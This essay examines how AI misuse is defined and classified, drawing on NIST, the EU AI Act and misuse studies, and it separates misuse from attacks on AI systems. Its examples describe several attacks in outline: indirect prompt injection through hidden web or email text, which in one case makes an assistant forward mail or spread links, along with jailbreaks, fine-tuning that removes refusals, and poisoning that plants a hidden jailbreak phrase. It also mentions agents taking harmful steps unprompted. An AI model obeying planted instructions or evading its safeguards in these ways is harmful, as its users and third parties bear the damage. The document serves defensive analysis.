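# Misuse of AI systems: defining the categories, assessing the risk and designing safeguards

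## What counts as misuse of an AI system

Misuse of an AI system is its deliberate use to cause harm or help cause it. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire received phone calls that used an AI-generated imitation of President Biden's voice, apparently as part of an attempt to keep people from voting. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu et al., 2024), a study of 191 cases from media reports, cites the calls as an example. The software worked as its developers had built it to, producing a convincing human voice, and the harm came from whoever chose the voice, the words and the phone numbers.

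Few people would dispute that this case counts as misuse, but similar cases are harder to classify. An attacker may corrupt a model without using it for anything, an employee may rely on a tool for a job its maker never had in mind, and a campaign may deceive people without breaking any rule. Lawmakers, standards bodies and researchers define misuse differently, and the definition affects what a developer has to test for and who is held responsible for the harm.

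### The system and the people around it

Article 3 of the EU AI Act lists predictions, content, recommendations and decisions among the outputs of an AI system. Predictive AI returns a label, score or forecast, as when a bank's model scores each card payment for fraud risk. Generative AI produces text, images, audio, video or code, as when a chatbot drafts a letter of complaint. Some generative systems are agents, which also use tools to act and could send the letter.

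A predictive system usually does one job, so its misuse depends on whom it is used on. Software that matches faces, for example, can find a missing child in a crowd, or a protester. A generative system can do thousands of jobs, so its developer can hardly foresee every misuse. *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), a draft guideline from the U.S. AI Safety Institute, then a unit of the American standards agency NIST, puts this problem first in its list of difficulties.

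A commercial chatbot has several components. The model is the trained network, stored as a very large file of numbers (the weights), that turns input into output. The company running the service inserts a system prompt before the user's question, with standing instructions such as "discuss only our bank's products". Filters, often smaller models, check the question on its way in and the answer on its way out. An account links the question to earlier ones from the same customer, and the company can suspend it. Tools let the model search the web, run code or send messages.

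A safeguard is any measure that makes misuse harder to commit or easier to detect, and each of these components can have one. Developers can remove dangerous material from the training data, train the model to refuse, run classifiers backed by human reviewers, or limit risky features to trusted customers. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025), a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes developers layering such measures so that the failure of one does limited damage. Most of these safeguards work only while the developer runs the service. Anyone who downloads a model with public weights gets it without the developer's filters or accounts, and can retrain it to refuse less. The U.S. AI Safety Institute warns that the developer then has very few ways to take the model back.

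One incident can involve several parties. Suppose a developer trains a model and a retailer, the deployer, builds a shopping assistant on it. A customer, the user, asks the assistant to find a cheap kettle. A dishonest seller, a third party, has added hidden text to a product page telling any AI that reads it to recommend that seller's kettle. The customer is the victim here, but a victim may never have used the system, like the voters in New Hampshire. The EU AI Act defines a "provider" as anyone who develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under their own name. A "deployer" is anyone who uses a system under their own authority, except in a personal, non-professional activity. Someone playing with an image generator at home is therefore a user in the ordinary sense but not a deployer under the Act.

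The seller's trick is a prompt injection, a set of instructions placed in a model's input to override those of its developer or user. It is indirect because a third party planted the text in material that the model reads. In a jailbreak, the user words an input to make the model produce what its restrictions forbid. Marchal and colleagues use "jailbreaking" more narrowly, only for attempts to remove a model's restrictions completely. NIST (2025) has published a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems.

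### Three definitions

The U.S. AI Safety Institute defines misuse risk as the risk that somebody will deliberately misuse a model to cause harm, and its guideline explicitly excludes accidents. The guideline's scope is much narrower than this definition. It covers large general-purpose models and harm to public safety or national security, such as weapons development, cyber-attacks, sexual images of children and intimate images of real people made without their consent. Using a chatbot to write threatening messages to a former partner fits the definition but is at best on the edge of the guideline's scope.

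Blauth, Gstrein and Zwitter (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence Crime*, cast a wider net by pairing malicious use with malicious abuse. On the "use" side the AI is a means of harming someone else, and they list social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or information), misinformation, hacking and autonomous weapons. The "abuse" side starts from the weaknesses of AI models themselves. It includes integrity attacks, which corrupt a system's behaviour, and membership inference attacks, which reveal whether a particular record was in the training data. It also includes algorithmic trading and, oddly for a list of malicious acts, "unintended AI outcomes". The typology does not pretend to be final. Marchal and colleagues build on it for generative AI and tidy it up: their "misuse" covers both harmful use and attacks on the systems, and excludes accidents and malfunctions with no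 discernible actor behind them. (Some people also speak of "abuse" when they mean cruelty towards the models, which is a different question.)

The third definition comes from a different tradition, product safety law. Under the EU AI Act, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use outside a system's intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". It does not require any intent to harm. The EU's Machinery Regulation of 2023, which applies from January 2027, has nearly the same definition, with "readily predictable human behaviour" as the test. For example, a worker might reach past a guard to clear a jam because stopping the machine takes ten minutes. He means no harm, but the manufacturer could have predicted his behaviour, and so has to include it in the risk assessment and account for it in the design. KAN's *Reasonably foreseeable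 misuse*, a short note from the German body that represents occupational safety interests in standardisation, describes the idea more plainly as the "expected use", which manufacturers must consider alongside the intended use.

The three definitions sort the same events differently:

| Event | Misuse risk (U.S. AI Safety Institute) | Malicious use and abuse (Blauth and colleagues) | Reasonably foreseeable misuse (EU AI Act) |
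|---|---|---|---|
| A fraudster clones a voice to deceive a victim's family | Yes | Yes, as use | Yes, if foreseeable and outside the intended purpose |
| A saboteur corrupts a model's training data | Only if harmful use of the model follows | Yes, as abuse | No; this is a matter for the Act's cybersecurity rules |
| A manager uses a CV-sorting tool to decide whom to dismiss | No, unless the aim is to harm | No, without malice | Yes, if foreseeable |

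The European definition of misuse is hard to apply to chatbots. It depends on the product's intended purpose, which the provider sets through its instructions, advertising and technical documents. This works for a circular saw, but when a company sells an assistant for "anything you need", very little falls outside the intended purpose, so it is unclear what would count as misuse.

Still, the broader definition suits its purpose, which is to give companies duties before anything has gone wrong, when there is no culprit with motives to examine. The narrower definition is more useful to people defending a system against determined opponents, because an opponent behaves differently from a careless customer.

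### Why intent matters, and why it is hard to see

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for AI audits, separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures because it treats threat modelling and quality assurance as different disciplines. The distinction matters because a failure rate that is acceptable in quality assurance may give almost no protection against misuse. If a fault makes a model give dangerous advice in one conversation in ten thousand, an ordinary user will probably never see it, but someone who wants that advice can try ten thousand times, notice which wording worked and pass it on.

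Intent also separates misuse from misalignment, in which a model pursues aims or behaves in ways that neither its developer nor its user intended. *What policy makers need to know about AI safety and security* (Rescorla, 2026) similarly distinguishes between systems that misbehave with no adversary present, attackers who craft inputs to control a system, and attackers who use the technology for harm. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as summarized by Inside Privacy, also separates malicious use from malfunctions and from the broader social effects of widespread deployment. The distinction between misuse and misalignment is harder to apply to agents, which may take harmful steps that nobody asked for.

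A recent European law uses both approaches at once. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act to ban systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent, or sexual abuse material involving children. For deployers the test is purpose: the ban on use applies only to someone who uses the system in order to make such material, and accidental generation does not count. A provider can break the law without any such purpose. It is enough that the system produces the material as a foreseeable and reproducible outcome, without significant technical modification, and lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards. In judging those safeguards, the provider must reckon with users who will foreseeably try to get round them, so "foreseeable misuse" takes in malicious users along with careless ones. (A private person who makes such an image for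 purely personal ends does not seem to be a deployer at all, given the Act's definition. Criminal law may still reach that person.)

One practical reason not to make the provider's duty depend on the user's intent is that the provider can rarely observe it. A nurse about to start a shift in an emergency department, a novelist checking a plot and someone planning to poison a relative could all ask, in the same words, which common medicines are dangerous in overdose and what the early signs look like. All three could receive the same answer. A capability or request that serves both legitimate and harmful ends is called dual use.

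Asking for a reason is of limited help because the poisoner can claim to be a nurse. The provider does have some other evidence. Earlier messages may mention a quarrel over an inheritance, a follow-up may ask how to avoid a doctor's suspicion, and a service for hospitals can verify that its customers work in one. But often the provider has only one short question from a new account. Even researchers studying finished incidents have to infer motives. Marchal and colleagues describe their own judgements of intent as "an educated guess" from the context in news reports.

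So the provider has to decide about the request without knowing the person, and usually does this by estimating risk. The U.S. AI Safety Institute and the EU AI Act define risk in nearly the same way, as the probability of a harm combined with its magnitude. Suppose, hypothetically, that one in 100,000 people who ask the overdose question means to hurt someone. Refusing everybody turns away 99,999 people with decent reasons, some of them worried parents, while the one who means harm can still find the answer in a library. If an answer would help someone kill thousands, the expected harm is much greater even at the same rate of bad intent. To estimate risk seriously, the provider has to describe who might do what with the answer (a threat profile) and discount what that person could manage without the model. The remainder is the marginal risk.

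Whether misuse leads to harm also depends on the user's motives and on means outside the model. The U.S. AI Safety Institute notes that serious harm often requires a chain of tasks, that a model may help with only a few of them, and that existing controls on physical materials may matter more than anything the model does.

### Misuse and the terms of service

Misuse and breach of a company's terms of service overlap, but each can occur without the other, so a breach is not a reliable working definition of misuse. A twelve-year-old who lies about her age to get help with fractions may be in breach, as may two flatmates who share a password, but neither case harms anyone. A tester may deliberately try to make a model produce forbidden material to find out whether its safeguards hold. The European Union explicitly allows for this, saying that its ban on sexual abuse material should not prevent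 legitimate compliance testing where national law provides a defence.

Marchal and colleagues found uses of generative AI in political outreach, self-promotion and advocacy that blur the line between authentic and deceptive communication but are not overtly malicious and do not clearly violate terms of service. It is arguable whether these uses count as misuse under a definition that requires deliberate harm. Their paper, *Generative AI Misuse*, classes them as "lower-level" forms of misuse.

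*The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a more troubling case. People who let an assistant guide their decisions also give influence to whoever controls it, and a malicious controller could nudge large numbers of them in a bad direction. This might be legal, breach no terms of service and be hard to recognise. If the controller runs the service, it also writes the terms. Tools built for crime, such as FraudGPT and WormGPT, which Jason Nurse names in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Misuse* (2026), raise the same difficulty more obviously, because a fraud tool's terms are unlikely to prohibit fraud.

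Whether a use is legal does not determine whether it is misuse. Nurse's encyclopedia entry defines misuse of generative AI as use for "harmful, unethical or unlawful purposes", which would include a dissident using a chatbot to draft a leaflet in a country that has outlawed criticism of the government. A definition based on harm excludes the dissident and can cover that government's use of AI to track its critics, which its laws may well permit.

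## Deciding whether an event is misuse of a system or an attack on it

An attack on an AI system is a deliberate act that makes it fail, leak information or drop its restrictions. Misuse can happen even when the system is working perfectly. People confuse the two partly because they often occur together. For example, someone who wants a chatbot's help with a fraud may have to attack its safeguards first.

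If a company treats an event as an attack, its security engineers look for a flaw to repair, whereas if it treats the event as misuse, the staff who enforce its usage rules look for an account to close. Mistaking an attack for misuse can leave the flaw unrepaired or shut out a customer who was the victim.

### Attacks on predictive AI

NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) classifies attacks on predictive AI separately from attacks on generative AI. It sorts attacks on predictive systems by whether they violate availability, integrity or privacy.

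An attack on availability keeps other people from using the system promptly and reliably. The attacker may send inputs that take an unusual amount of computation, which requires only the ability to submit queries. Or the attacker may corrupt the training data, which is called poisoning. For example, if a spam filter learns from the messages employees report, someone who gets enough ordinary business language into those reports could make the filter block invoices until the company turns it off. Researchers described poisoning attacks on spam filters as early as 2008.

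An attack on integrity makes the system give wrong answers that suit the attacker. In a well-known example, small changes to the image of a stop sign lead a vision model to read it as a speed limit sign. Here the attacker alters the input, not the model, but poisoning can have the same effect.

A privacy attack extracts restricted information about the training data or the model. One example is membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. If an HIV clinic trained the model on its patients' records, learning that a man's record was among them may reveal his diagnosis. NIST's privacy class also includes attempts to reconstruct the model itself, which can expose trade secrets.

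In all three cases the system has stopped doing its job properly. There is no fourth class for a predictive system that does its job well for a bad purpose, because the classification covers only technical attacks that exploit the way machine learning systems learn from data. Even ordinary break-ins to the servers on which a model runs fall under older cybersecurity classifications instead.

Calling an event an attack in this sense also doesn't imply that the attacker did anything wrong. A protester whose patterned glasses defeat a face-recognition camera has committed an integrity violation. Artists can use published tools to poison images of their own work, so that a model trained on them learns the wrong things. Vassilev and colleagues note that the developers of these tools meant to protect copyright, but that other people could use them to do damage.

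### Predictive systems that work as designed

*Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022) reported that, in under six hours, drug-discovery software had proposed about 40,000 molecules that it scored as likely to be highly toxic, including known nerve agents. The researchers ran the software themselves to demonstrate the danger, and made none of the molecules. The software combines a generator that proposes molecules with models that predict their properties, so the example is not purely predictive. Still, none of NIST's three properties failed, because nobody had disabled the software, corrupted its predictions or extracted its secrets.

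Article 5 of the EU AI Act, which lists prohibited practices, has clearer examples. It bans certain kinds of social scoring, in which authorities or companies rate people on their behaviour and then treat them badly in an unrelated setting or out of proportion to what they did. It bans using only a personality profile to predict that somebody will commit a crime. Employers and schools may not use AI to infer people's emotions from their faces or voices, except for medical or safety reasons. The Act also bans using biometric data to sort individuals by presumed religion, political opinion, trade union membership or sexual orientation.

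A better model would not solve these problems and in some cases would make them worse. Software that guesses sexual orientation from photographs is dangerous when it guesses wrongly, but an accurate version would be more useful to a government that persecutes gay people.

An operator can breach Article 5 without misusing AI, if misuse means deliberate harm. A head teacher might breach it by installing emotion-reading cameras to try to help bored pupils. An employer who scans faces to find likely union members and dismiss them is misusing AI by almost any definition, but the system could still pass a security audit that checked only availability, integrity and privacy. Anyone assessing a predictive system therefore has to ask separately what its operator intends to use it for.

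### From "abuse" to "misuse enablement"

NIST has a fourth class for generative AI, and its definition changed substantially between editions. The January 2024 edition of *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2024) calls it "abuse", which occurs when an attacker "repurposes a GenAI system's intended use to achieve their own objectives". The examples given are hate speech, media that incites violence against particular groups, and text, images or code for cyber-attacks.

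The examples show that the class is about harmful use. The definition's literal wording would also cover a student who gets an airline's chatbot to do his homework, since he has repurposed the system for his own objectives. An investigator applying the definition therefore has to find out what somebody did with the output, or meant to do with it.

This edition's abuse category also includes some indirect prompt injections, in which a third party plants the instructions. These can lead to fraud, the spread of malicious software and manipulation of the user. In one experiment, researchers got Microsoft's Bing chatbot to deny that Albert Einstein had won a Nobel Prize. But the edition lists wrong summaries of documents and search results under both integrity violations and abuse, so two people could follow the text carefully and still classify the same event differently.

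The March 2025 edition replaced abuse with "misuse enablement". Vassilev and colleagues define this as a deliberate attempt to get round "technical restrictions imposed by the GenAI system's owner", such as system prompts and training that teaches a model to refuse. The restrictions may exist to prevent harm to others, but the definition no longer depends on whether anyone caused or intended harm. It applies regardless of which kinds of misuse the developer wants to prevent.

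The change makes sense for people who defend models. Wording that gets one kind of forbidden answer out of a model will often get other kinds too, and may work on a different company's model. A classification built on harmful uses would have to list the same trick under fraud, weapons and hate speech. The new class puts all jailbreaks in one place, and the list does not need rewriting when a developer adds a rule. Circumvention is also easier to observe than purpose. Defenders can see from a log that a model refused a request six times and complied on the seventh, but they usually can't see what the customer did with the answer.

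The class includes jailbreaks and what NIST calls fine-tuning circumvention, which is further training that removes a model's tendency to refuse. People can do this to a model whose weights are public, and sometimes through a paid service that lets customers adapt a model. Poisoning can have a similar result. An attacker who plants the right examples in the training data may create a hidden phrase that works as a jailbreak for anyone who knows it, including people the attacker has never met.

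A drawback of the March 2025 definition is that it leaves out harmful use that meets no restriction. Suppose a fraudster asks an ordinary chatbot for a letter telling tenants that their landlord has changed bank accounts. A property manager could plausibly make the same request, so the model writes the letter, and the fraudster adds his own account number. He hasn't circumvented any restrictions, and the same would be true if he used a model that never had any. The January 2024 edition would have called both cases abuse, but under the March 2025 definition neither is any kind of attack.

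The new definition also depends heavily on what the owner chose to restrict. If a retailer instructs its shopping assistant to discuss only kitchen equipment, a customer who persuades it to write a sonnet has committed misuse enablement under the definition's wording. A careless company that sets no restrictions cannot suffer misuse enablement, however much harm people do with its model, so a count of such attacks would make the company look safer than it is.

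The word "owner" is also awkward here. Someone who downloads a model and runs it at home owns that system in the ordinary sense, but if she retrains it to stop refusing, she removes the developer's restrictions rather than her own. Including fine-tuning circumvention in the class implies that the developer's restrictions still count. That seems the sensible reading, but the definition would be clearer if it said so.

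The March 2025 definition describes a kind of attack, and does so better than its predecessor did. It becomes a problem when a company adopts "misuse enablement" as its definition of misuse and stops looking for harm that people cause without bypassing its safeguards.

In November 2026, NIST (2026) released a draft of the next edition, which concentrates on attacks on agents and has a separate index for them. NIST now writes "SI", for super intelligence, where it used to write "AI". Comments on the draft close on December 18, 2026, and the March 2025 edition by Vassilev and colleagues remains the latest final version. That edition's numbered index, which can be used to file incidents, has no number for fine-tuning circumvention, and NIST has acknowledged an error on the index's first page.

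### Other ways to draw the line

Marchal and colleagues count attacks on AI systems as misuse. This definition suits a survey of what people do with and to these systems, because the researchers don't have to decide whether fraud committed with a jailbroken model is misuse or an attack. It is less useful to a company that has to decide which staff to call when an incident happens.

The U.S. AI Safety Institute's draft guideline on misuse risk separates unauthorized access from unauthorized use. A thief who copies a model's weights from the developer's servers has gained unauthorized access. A paying customer who asks for help with a weapon is allowed to access the model but not to use it for that purpose. The two problems need different defences, such as secure servers to prevent theft and monitoring to detect misuse by customers. They are connected, though, because a thief can misuse the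 stolen model where the developer cannot intervene.

Indirect prompt injection does not fit easily into either category. The attacker may never log in to anything. He publishes a web page, which anyone may do, and an AI system reads it while carrying out a legitimate user's request. Both the request and the system's access to the page are authorized. The harm occurs because the model follows text on the page as an instruction when it should have treated it as information.

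*Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)*, a preliminary NIST draft by Megas, Cuthill and colleagues (2025), divides the work of protecting an organisation into three areas. "Secure" means protecting the organisation's own AI systems and the data and suppliers they depend on. "Defend" means using AI to improve its defences, for instance by sorting through security alerts. "Thwart" means preparing for attackers who use AI. Even a bakery with no AI systems of its own has to prepare for attackers who use AI to write convincing emails in its flour supplier's name.

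The distinction between Secure and Thwart is close to the one between attack and misuse, from a possible victim's point of view. Recent incidents show why an organisation needs both. GAO's *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report from the U.S. Congress's audit office, describes an attacker with little skill who used several commercial AI services to mount a widespread attack in February 2026. The attacker broke into devices with stolen login details, exploiting weak passwords and missing second login checks. Because AI was the attacker's tool and the targets were ordinary devices, securing an organisation's AI models would not have stopped the attack, but better passwords might have.

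This division leaves a gap for companies that supply AI. If a customer uses a company's chatbot to defraud a pensioner, nobody has attacked the company, and its own systems may be secure. The NIST draft also covers only cybersecurity, so it excludes much of the misuse that worries the public, including intimate images made without consent. NIST planned to publish a fuller public draft in 2026.

Some companies prefer not to separate misuse from attacks. The *Cisco Integrated AI Security and Safety Framework Report* (2025) puts harmful content, corrupted models, prompt injection and the misuse of agents into a single scheme, on the grounds that existing frameworks, including NIST's, each cover only part of the problem. Fewer events should be left unclassified under a single scheme, but people using it still have to decide whether each event calls for repairing the system or stopping the person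 responsible.

### Four questions about an event

An investigator can usually decide whether an event is misuse of a system or an attack on it by asking four questions. They work best in this order, because a wrong answer about who acted tends to make the other answers wrong too.

1. Who acted? It may have been the account holder, a third party who planted something, an employee, or the company operating the system. If nobody acted deliberately, the event is an accident or a malfunction, or perhaps an agent causing harm unprompted.
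2. Who was harmed, or would have been? The answer may be the user, an outsider, the company, or no one.
3. Which property failed? If the system became unavailable, gave answers that served an attacker or leaked information, somebody probably attacked it. If it worked normally, the investigator should look harder at the purpose of the use.
4. Did anyone circumvent a restriction? The investigator needs to identify the particular restriction and who set it. "The model shouldn't have said that" is not enough, because the developer may never have tried to prevent it.

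An event is an attack if somebody deliberately made a property fail or circumvented a restriction. It is misuse if somebody deliberately used the system to cause harm. The two conditions are independent, so an event can meet both or neither.

The name of a technique does not determine whether an event is misuse of a system or an attack on it. In the 2025 index for generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues list prompt injection under availability, integrity, privacy and misuse, because people can use it to disable a system, corrupt its answers, extract information or get around its restrictions.

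Suppose an office worker's email assistant sends a dangerous link to all 300 people in her address book, and the provider's monitoring software flags her account for spam. At first glance, this looks like misuse by a customer, and the standard response would be to suspend her account.

The logs, however, show that a minute earlier the assistant had opened an incoming message containing hidden instructions to send copies of the message to every contact. The sender of that message was the person who acted, and the people harmed include the office worker and any contacts who click the link. Integrity failed because the assistant carried out the attacker's task instead of hers. The attacker also circumvented a restriction, since the provider had trained the assistant not to follow instructions in incoming mail. The event was both an attack on the assistant and misuse of it, by a person who has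 no account with the provider. Vassilev and colleagues describe injections that spread in this way and compare them to computer worms.

Indirect prompt injection exploits a flaw in language models, which receive instructions and data together as one run of text. Older database software had a similar weakness, which let attackers enter commands in a form that asked for a name. Indirect prompt injection is therefore a security problem even when its results look like ordinary fraud. The two NIST editions reflect some uncertainty about this. The 2024 edition has a separate heading for abuse by indirect injection. The 2025 edition drops the heading and says that such attacks can violate "at least" availability, integrity and privacy, although its diagram still shows indirect injection as a route to misuse. The 2025 edition also says that the person harmed is often the system's main user.

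### A grid of harm and circumvention

Combining the last question with whether there was harmful use gives a simple grid. "Harmful use" here means that somebody used the system's output or actions to cause harm, or tried to.

| | Someone circumvented a restriction | No one circumvented a restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful use | A fraudster jailbreaks a chatbot to write fake bank emails. Hidden text makes an assistant forward its user's private mail, against its developer's restrictions. | A fraudster writes the same emails with an unrestricted model. An employer scans faces to find union members and dismiss them. |
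| No harmful use | A researcher jailbreaks a model and reports the method to its developer. A novelist retrains a model with public weights so that it will write violent scenes. | A nurse asks which medicines are dangerous in overdose. A saboteur corrupts a spam filter's training data. |

The left-hand column corresponds roughly to NIST's misuse enablement, and the top row to its earlier class of abuse. The jailbroken fraud fits both definitions, the unrestricted fraud fits only the older one, and the researcher's case fits only the newer one. Vassilev and colleagues noted in 2024 that not every adversary is malicious and that some want to warn the public about a weakness. If the researcher's employer or the developer has agreed to the test, it may not break any rules.

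The nurse and the saboteur both fall in the bottom right-hand cell of the grid, although the nurse has done nothing wrong and the saboteur has attacked the filter, without using its output for anything. Only the question about properties tells them apart, so an investigator who went straight to the grid could miss attacks on availability.

Where an indirect prompt injection falls in the grid depends on whether the developer tried to prevent it. In the grid's example, the developer had tried to stop the assistant from obeying text in incoming mail. If the developer of a shopping assistant never considered the problem, the assistant may follow hidden text and recommend an overpriced kettle, and the attacker has bypassed no restriction. That case belongs one cell to the right, but the customer is just as much a victim and the flaw needs fixing just as much.

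Removing safeguards from a model with public weights can involve two people who belong in different cells of the grid. The novelist who retrains the model circumvents its restrictions but harms nobody. If she then posts her version online, a fraudster can download it and write his emails without having to circumvent any safeguards, which puts him in the top right-hand cell. Her responsibility for his fraud depends on what she knew and intended, which the grid does not cover.

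Who should handle a case depends partly on how a company is organised, and there is no accepted standard. NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 400 participants, covers attacks on systems together with harms from misuse or malfunction. It lists the division of responsibilities among developers, deployers and users as unfinished work. The following allocation is a reasonable starting point. "Trust and safety" is the usual name for the staff who enforce a service's rules on its users.

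| Case | First team to handle it | First step |
|---|---|---|
| Fraud with a jailbroken chatbot | Trust and safety at the provider | Suspend the account, then pass the jailbreak to the engineers who maintain the safeguards |
| Hidden text that makes an assistant forward private mail | Security incident response at the provider or deployer | Cut off the assistant's access to mail, then warn the user |
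| Fraud with an unrestricted model | Fraud investigators at the bank, and the police | Stop the payments and trace the money |
| Face scans to find union members | Legal and compliance staff, or a regulator | Stop the scans and preserve the records |
| A researcher's jailbreak | The team that receives reports of flaws | Reproduce the jailbreak and thank the researcher |
| Safeguards removed from public weights | The developer's staff responsible for model releases | Find out whether the altered copy is circulating and what it can do |
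| Corrupted training data for a spam filter | Security incident response, with the engineers who train the filter | Return to an earlier version of the filter |

The table leaves out the nurse because nobody needs to handle her case. If a filter blocks her question, that is a mistake for the people who maintain the filter to correct.

Some of these cases need two teams, and the handover between them is easy to neglect. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that after a successful jailbreak, a provider might ban a user who seems malicious or repair the weakness. The provider needs to do both, because other customers can still use a banned fraudster's method, and a fraudster who keeps his account can look for another weakness. Neither response is possible if the fraudster runs an unrestricted model on his own computer. The developer may then learn of the fraud only from news reports, and staff at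 the victim's bank are best placed to limit the damage.

The first classification will often be wrong, because the provider sees the output before it understands the cause. In the office worker's case, a temporary block on outgoing mail would have protected her contacts whether the event was misuse or an attack. The provider could then have read the logs before deciding whether to close her account.

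## Choosing a set of misuse categories

A misuse category is a named class of harmful use, such as fraud or election interference. Companies write categories into their rules, researchers design tests around them, and engineers train filters to recognise them. A harm that fits no category may therefore be missed by all three.

*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* cites a count of at least 74 taxonomies of AI risk, one of which has 314 types of risk taken from regulations and company policies. The taxonomies differ partly because people built them for different purposes.

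### Six ways to sort the same event

Suppose a fraudster clones a managing director's voice from a recording of the director's speech at a conference. Using the cloned voice, the fraudster phones an accounts clerk at the director's company, claims to be travelling, and asks her to send £40,000 to a new supplier before the bank closes. She sends it.

A list based on harmful content sorts events by what the system produced. Such lists suit filters, which can examine only the text, image or sound. They also work well for material that is harmful whoever holds it, such as sexual images of children. They work badly here, because a recording of a man asking for an invoice to be paid contains nothing objectionable. They also fit agents poorly. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that a generative system's output can now be an action, such as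 opening a file or moving money.

Sorting by tactic groups cases by what the person did with the system, which in this case was to impersonate someone. This suits people who design defences, because one defence often works against a tactic whatever its purpose. For example, a rule that staff must ring the director back on a known number would stop both a thief and a prankster.

The fraudster's goal was money. Police and fraud analysts need to know people's goals, because a goal affects how hard someone will try and what would deter them. But somebody has to infer the goal, often from very little evidence.

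Developers who test a model before release often sort misuse by capability domain, such as biology or hacking. They can measure what a model can do before anyone has misused it, and set a threshold at which stronger safeguards become mandatory.

Misuse can also be categorised by victim. In the clerk's case, the victims were the employer, which lost the money, and the director, who lost control over how his voice was used. Victim categories suit support services and any duty to protect a particular group. For example, OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) have a section on young people, and the company reports apparent child sexual abuse material to a national centre in the United States.

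Finally, lawyers and prosecutors classify misuse by whether it is legal. A global service can't rely on this alone, because laws differ between countries. The first prohibition in Anthropic's *Usage Policy* includes breaking the laws of the user's jurisdiction, so what it covers depends on where the user is.

Most published lists mix several of these principles, which is a common reason why one event fits two categories.

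### A list built from reported cases

Marchal and colleagues sorted misuse mainly by tactic. They took a first set of categories from earlier research and revised it as they read 191 cases reported between January 2023 and March 2024. Two researchers coded each report independently, and the team discussed disagreements until they reached consensus.

Ten of their tactics exploit what a generative system can do:

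- Five involve realistic depictions of people: impersonation, appropriated likeness, sockpuppeting (running accounts for invented people), intimate images made without consent, and child sexual abuse material.
- Three involve realistic depictions of other things: falsification, infringement of intellectual property, and counterfeiting.
- Two concern how people use the output: scaling and amplification, and targeting and personalisation.

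The researchers separated the tactics that depict people by whether the person is real, whether the depiction is static or acts in real time, and what the depiction is for. A fake politician phoning voters is impersonation, while a fake photograph of a celebrity in a country she has never visited is appropriated likeness. Sexual images have their own categories because services generally forbid them regardless of their purpose.

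Another set of tactics compromises the AI system itself, for example by jailbreaking it or poisoning its training data. The paper's text refers to eight of these tactics, but its table lists nine.

Nearly nine in ten cases involved exploiting a system's capabilities. Because a case could involve several tactics, the researchers recorded 249 uses of tactics, 55 of which were impersonation. Only 30 were compromises, and 28 of those were research demonstrations. The two real-world compromises were an image-poisoning tool for artists and FreedomGPT, a chatbot that produces uncensored content.

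The leading goals were these:

| Goal | Share |
|---|---|
| Manipulating opinion | 27% |
| Making money from products and services | 21% |
| Scams and fraud | 18% |
| Research | 15% |
| Harassment | 6% |
| Reaching a larger audience | 4% |

Marchal and colleagues describe these as shares of cases, but they calculated them from the 249 tactic counts. A scam that combined three tactics therefore counts three times as much as one that used a single tactic.

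The table that crosses tactics with goals is more informative than either list alone. Impersonation was used for fraud 22 times and for opinion manipulation 20 times, so knowing the tactic barely helps an investigator tell which of the two is involved. Intimate images were used for profit 11 times and for harassment 8 times. A payment company could act against people who sell such images, but probably not against a classmate who uses them to bully someone.

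Press reports are a skewed sample because journalists prefer striking stories, companies keep some attacks private, and undetected operations go unreported. The keywords for the manual search included "deepfake" and "fake" but not "fraud" or "weapon". Two goals on the full list, surveillance and market manipulation, have no cases in the count. Governments rarely disclose that they use AI to track their critics. The cases are also old for this field, and people have collected a good deal of incident data since 2025.

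The list of goals has no row for biological or chemical weapons. Someone classifying cases could put an attempted attack under terrorism and extremism, but the four tactic counts there are all for fake personas or mass-produced content, which call for quite different defences from a weapons attack. A list based on frequency is likely to have gaps like this. Even if the 191 cases were a random sample of all misuse, a kind of misuse that made up one case in 1,000 would have an 83% chance of not appearing (0.999 to the power of 191). Any case that did appear would count the same as a fake travel guide on Amazon. A developer who worries about catastrophes has to add rows for them based on how bad the harm could be.

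### Lists built from risks and rules

NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a profile of that framework for generative AI, has such a row, and puts it first. Its twelve risks are:

1. information or capabilities for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons
2. confabulation, meaning confident falsehoods
3. dangerous, violent or hateful content
4. data privacy
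5. environmental impacts
6. harmful bias or homogenization
7. human-AI configuration, which includes over-reliance and emotional entanglement
8. information integrity
9. information security
10. intellectual property
11. obscene, degrading or abusive content
12. value chain and component integration

NIST included the weapons risk even though it noted that, in research available in July 2024, language models had given little more help than a search engine. It seems to have done so because the harm could be severe.

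This list covers everything that might go wrong, so a company that wants only misuse categories has to select from it. A footnote counts six of the risks as misuse by humans: weapons, privacy, human-AI configuration, abusive content, information integrity and information security. I would not copy that selection without changes. Human-AI configuration includes over-reliance on a chatbot, which is rarely deliberate. The footnote also classes dangerous or violent recommendations as technical failures, so a company that copied it could leave incitement out of its misuse list.

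Fraud has no heading in NIST's profile. Impersonation comes under information integrity and phishing under information security, which also covers attacks on AI systems.

Categories can also change for political reasons. NIST is revising the parent document, *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023), and in a July 2025 plan the White House told NIST to remove the framework's references to misinformation, among other subjects. A company that borrows its categories from a government should keep its own copy of the definitions.

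AI companies' usage policies are a different kind of list because they set rules for customers. OpenAI's policy, in force since November 20, 2026, groups most of its prohibitions under aims such as "Protect people" and "Respect privacy". Anthropic has fifteen universal prohibitions, which took effect on November 12, 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a site that tracks such documents. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) has four groups: dangerous or illegal activities, security, sexually explicit or violent or hateful material, and misleading activities.

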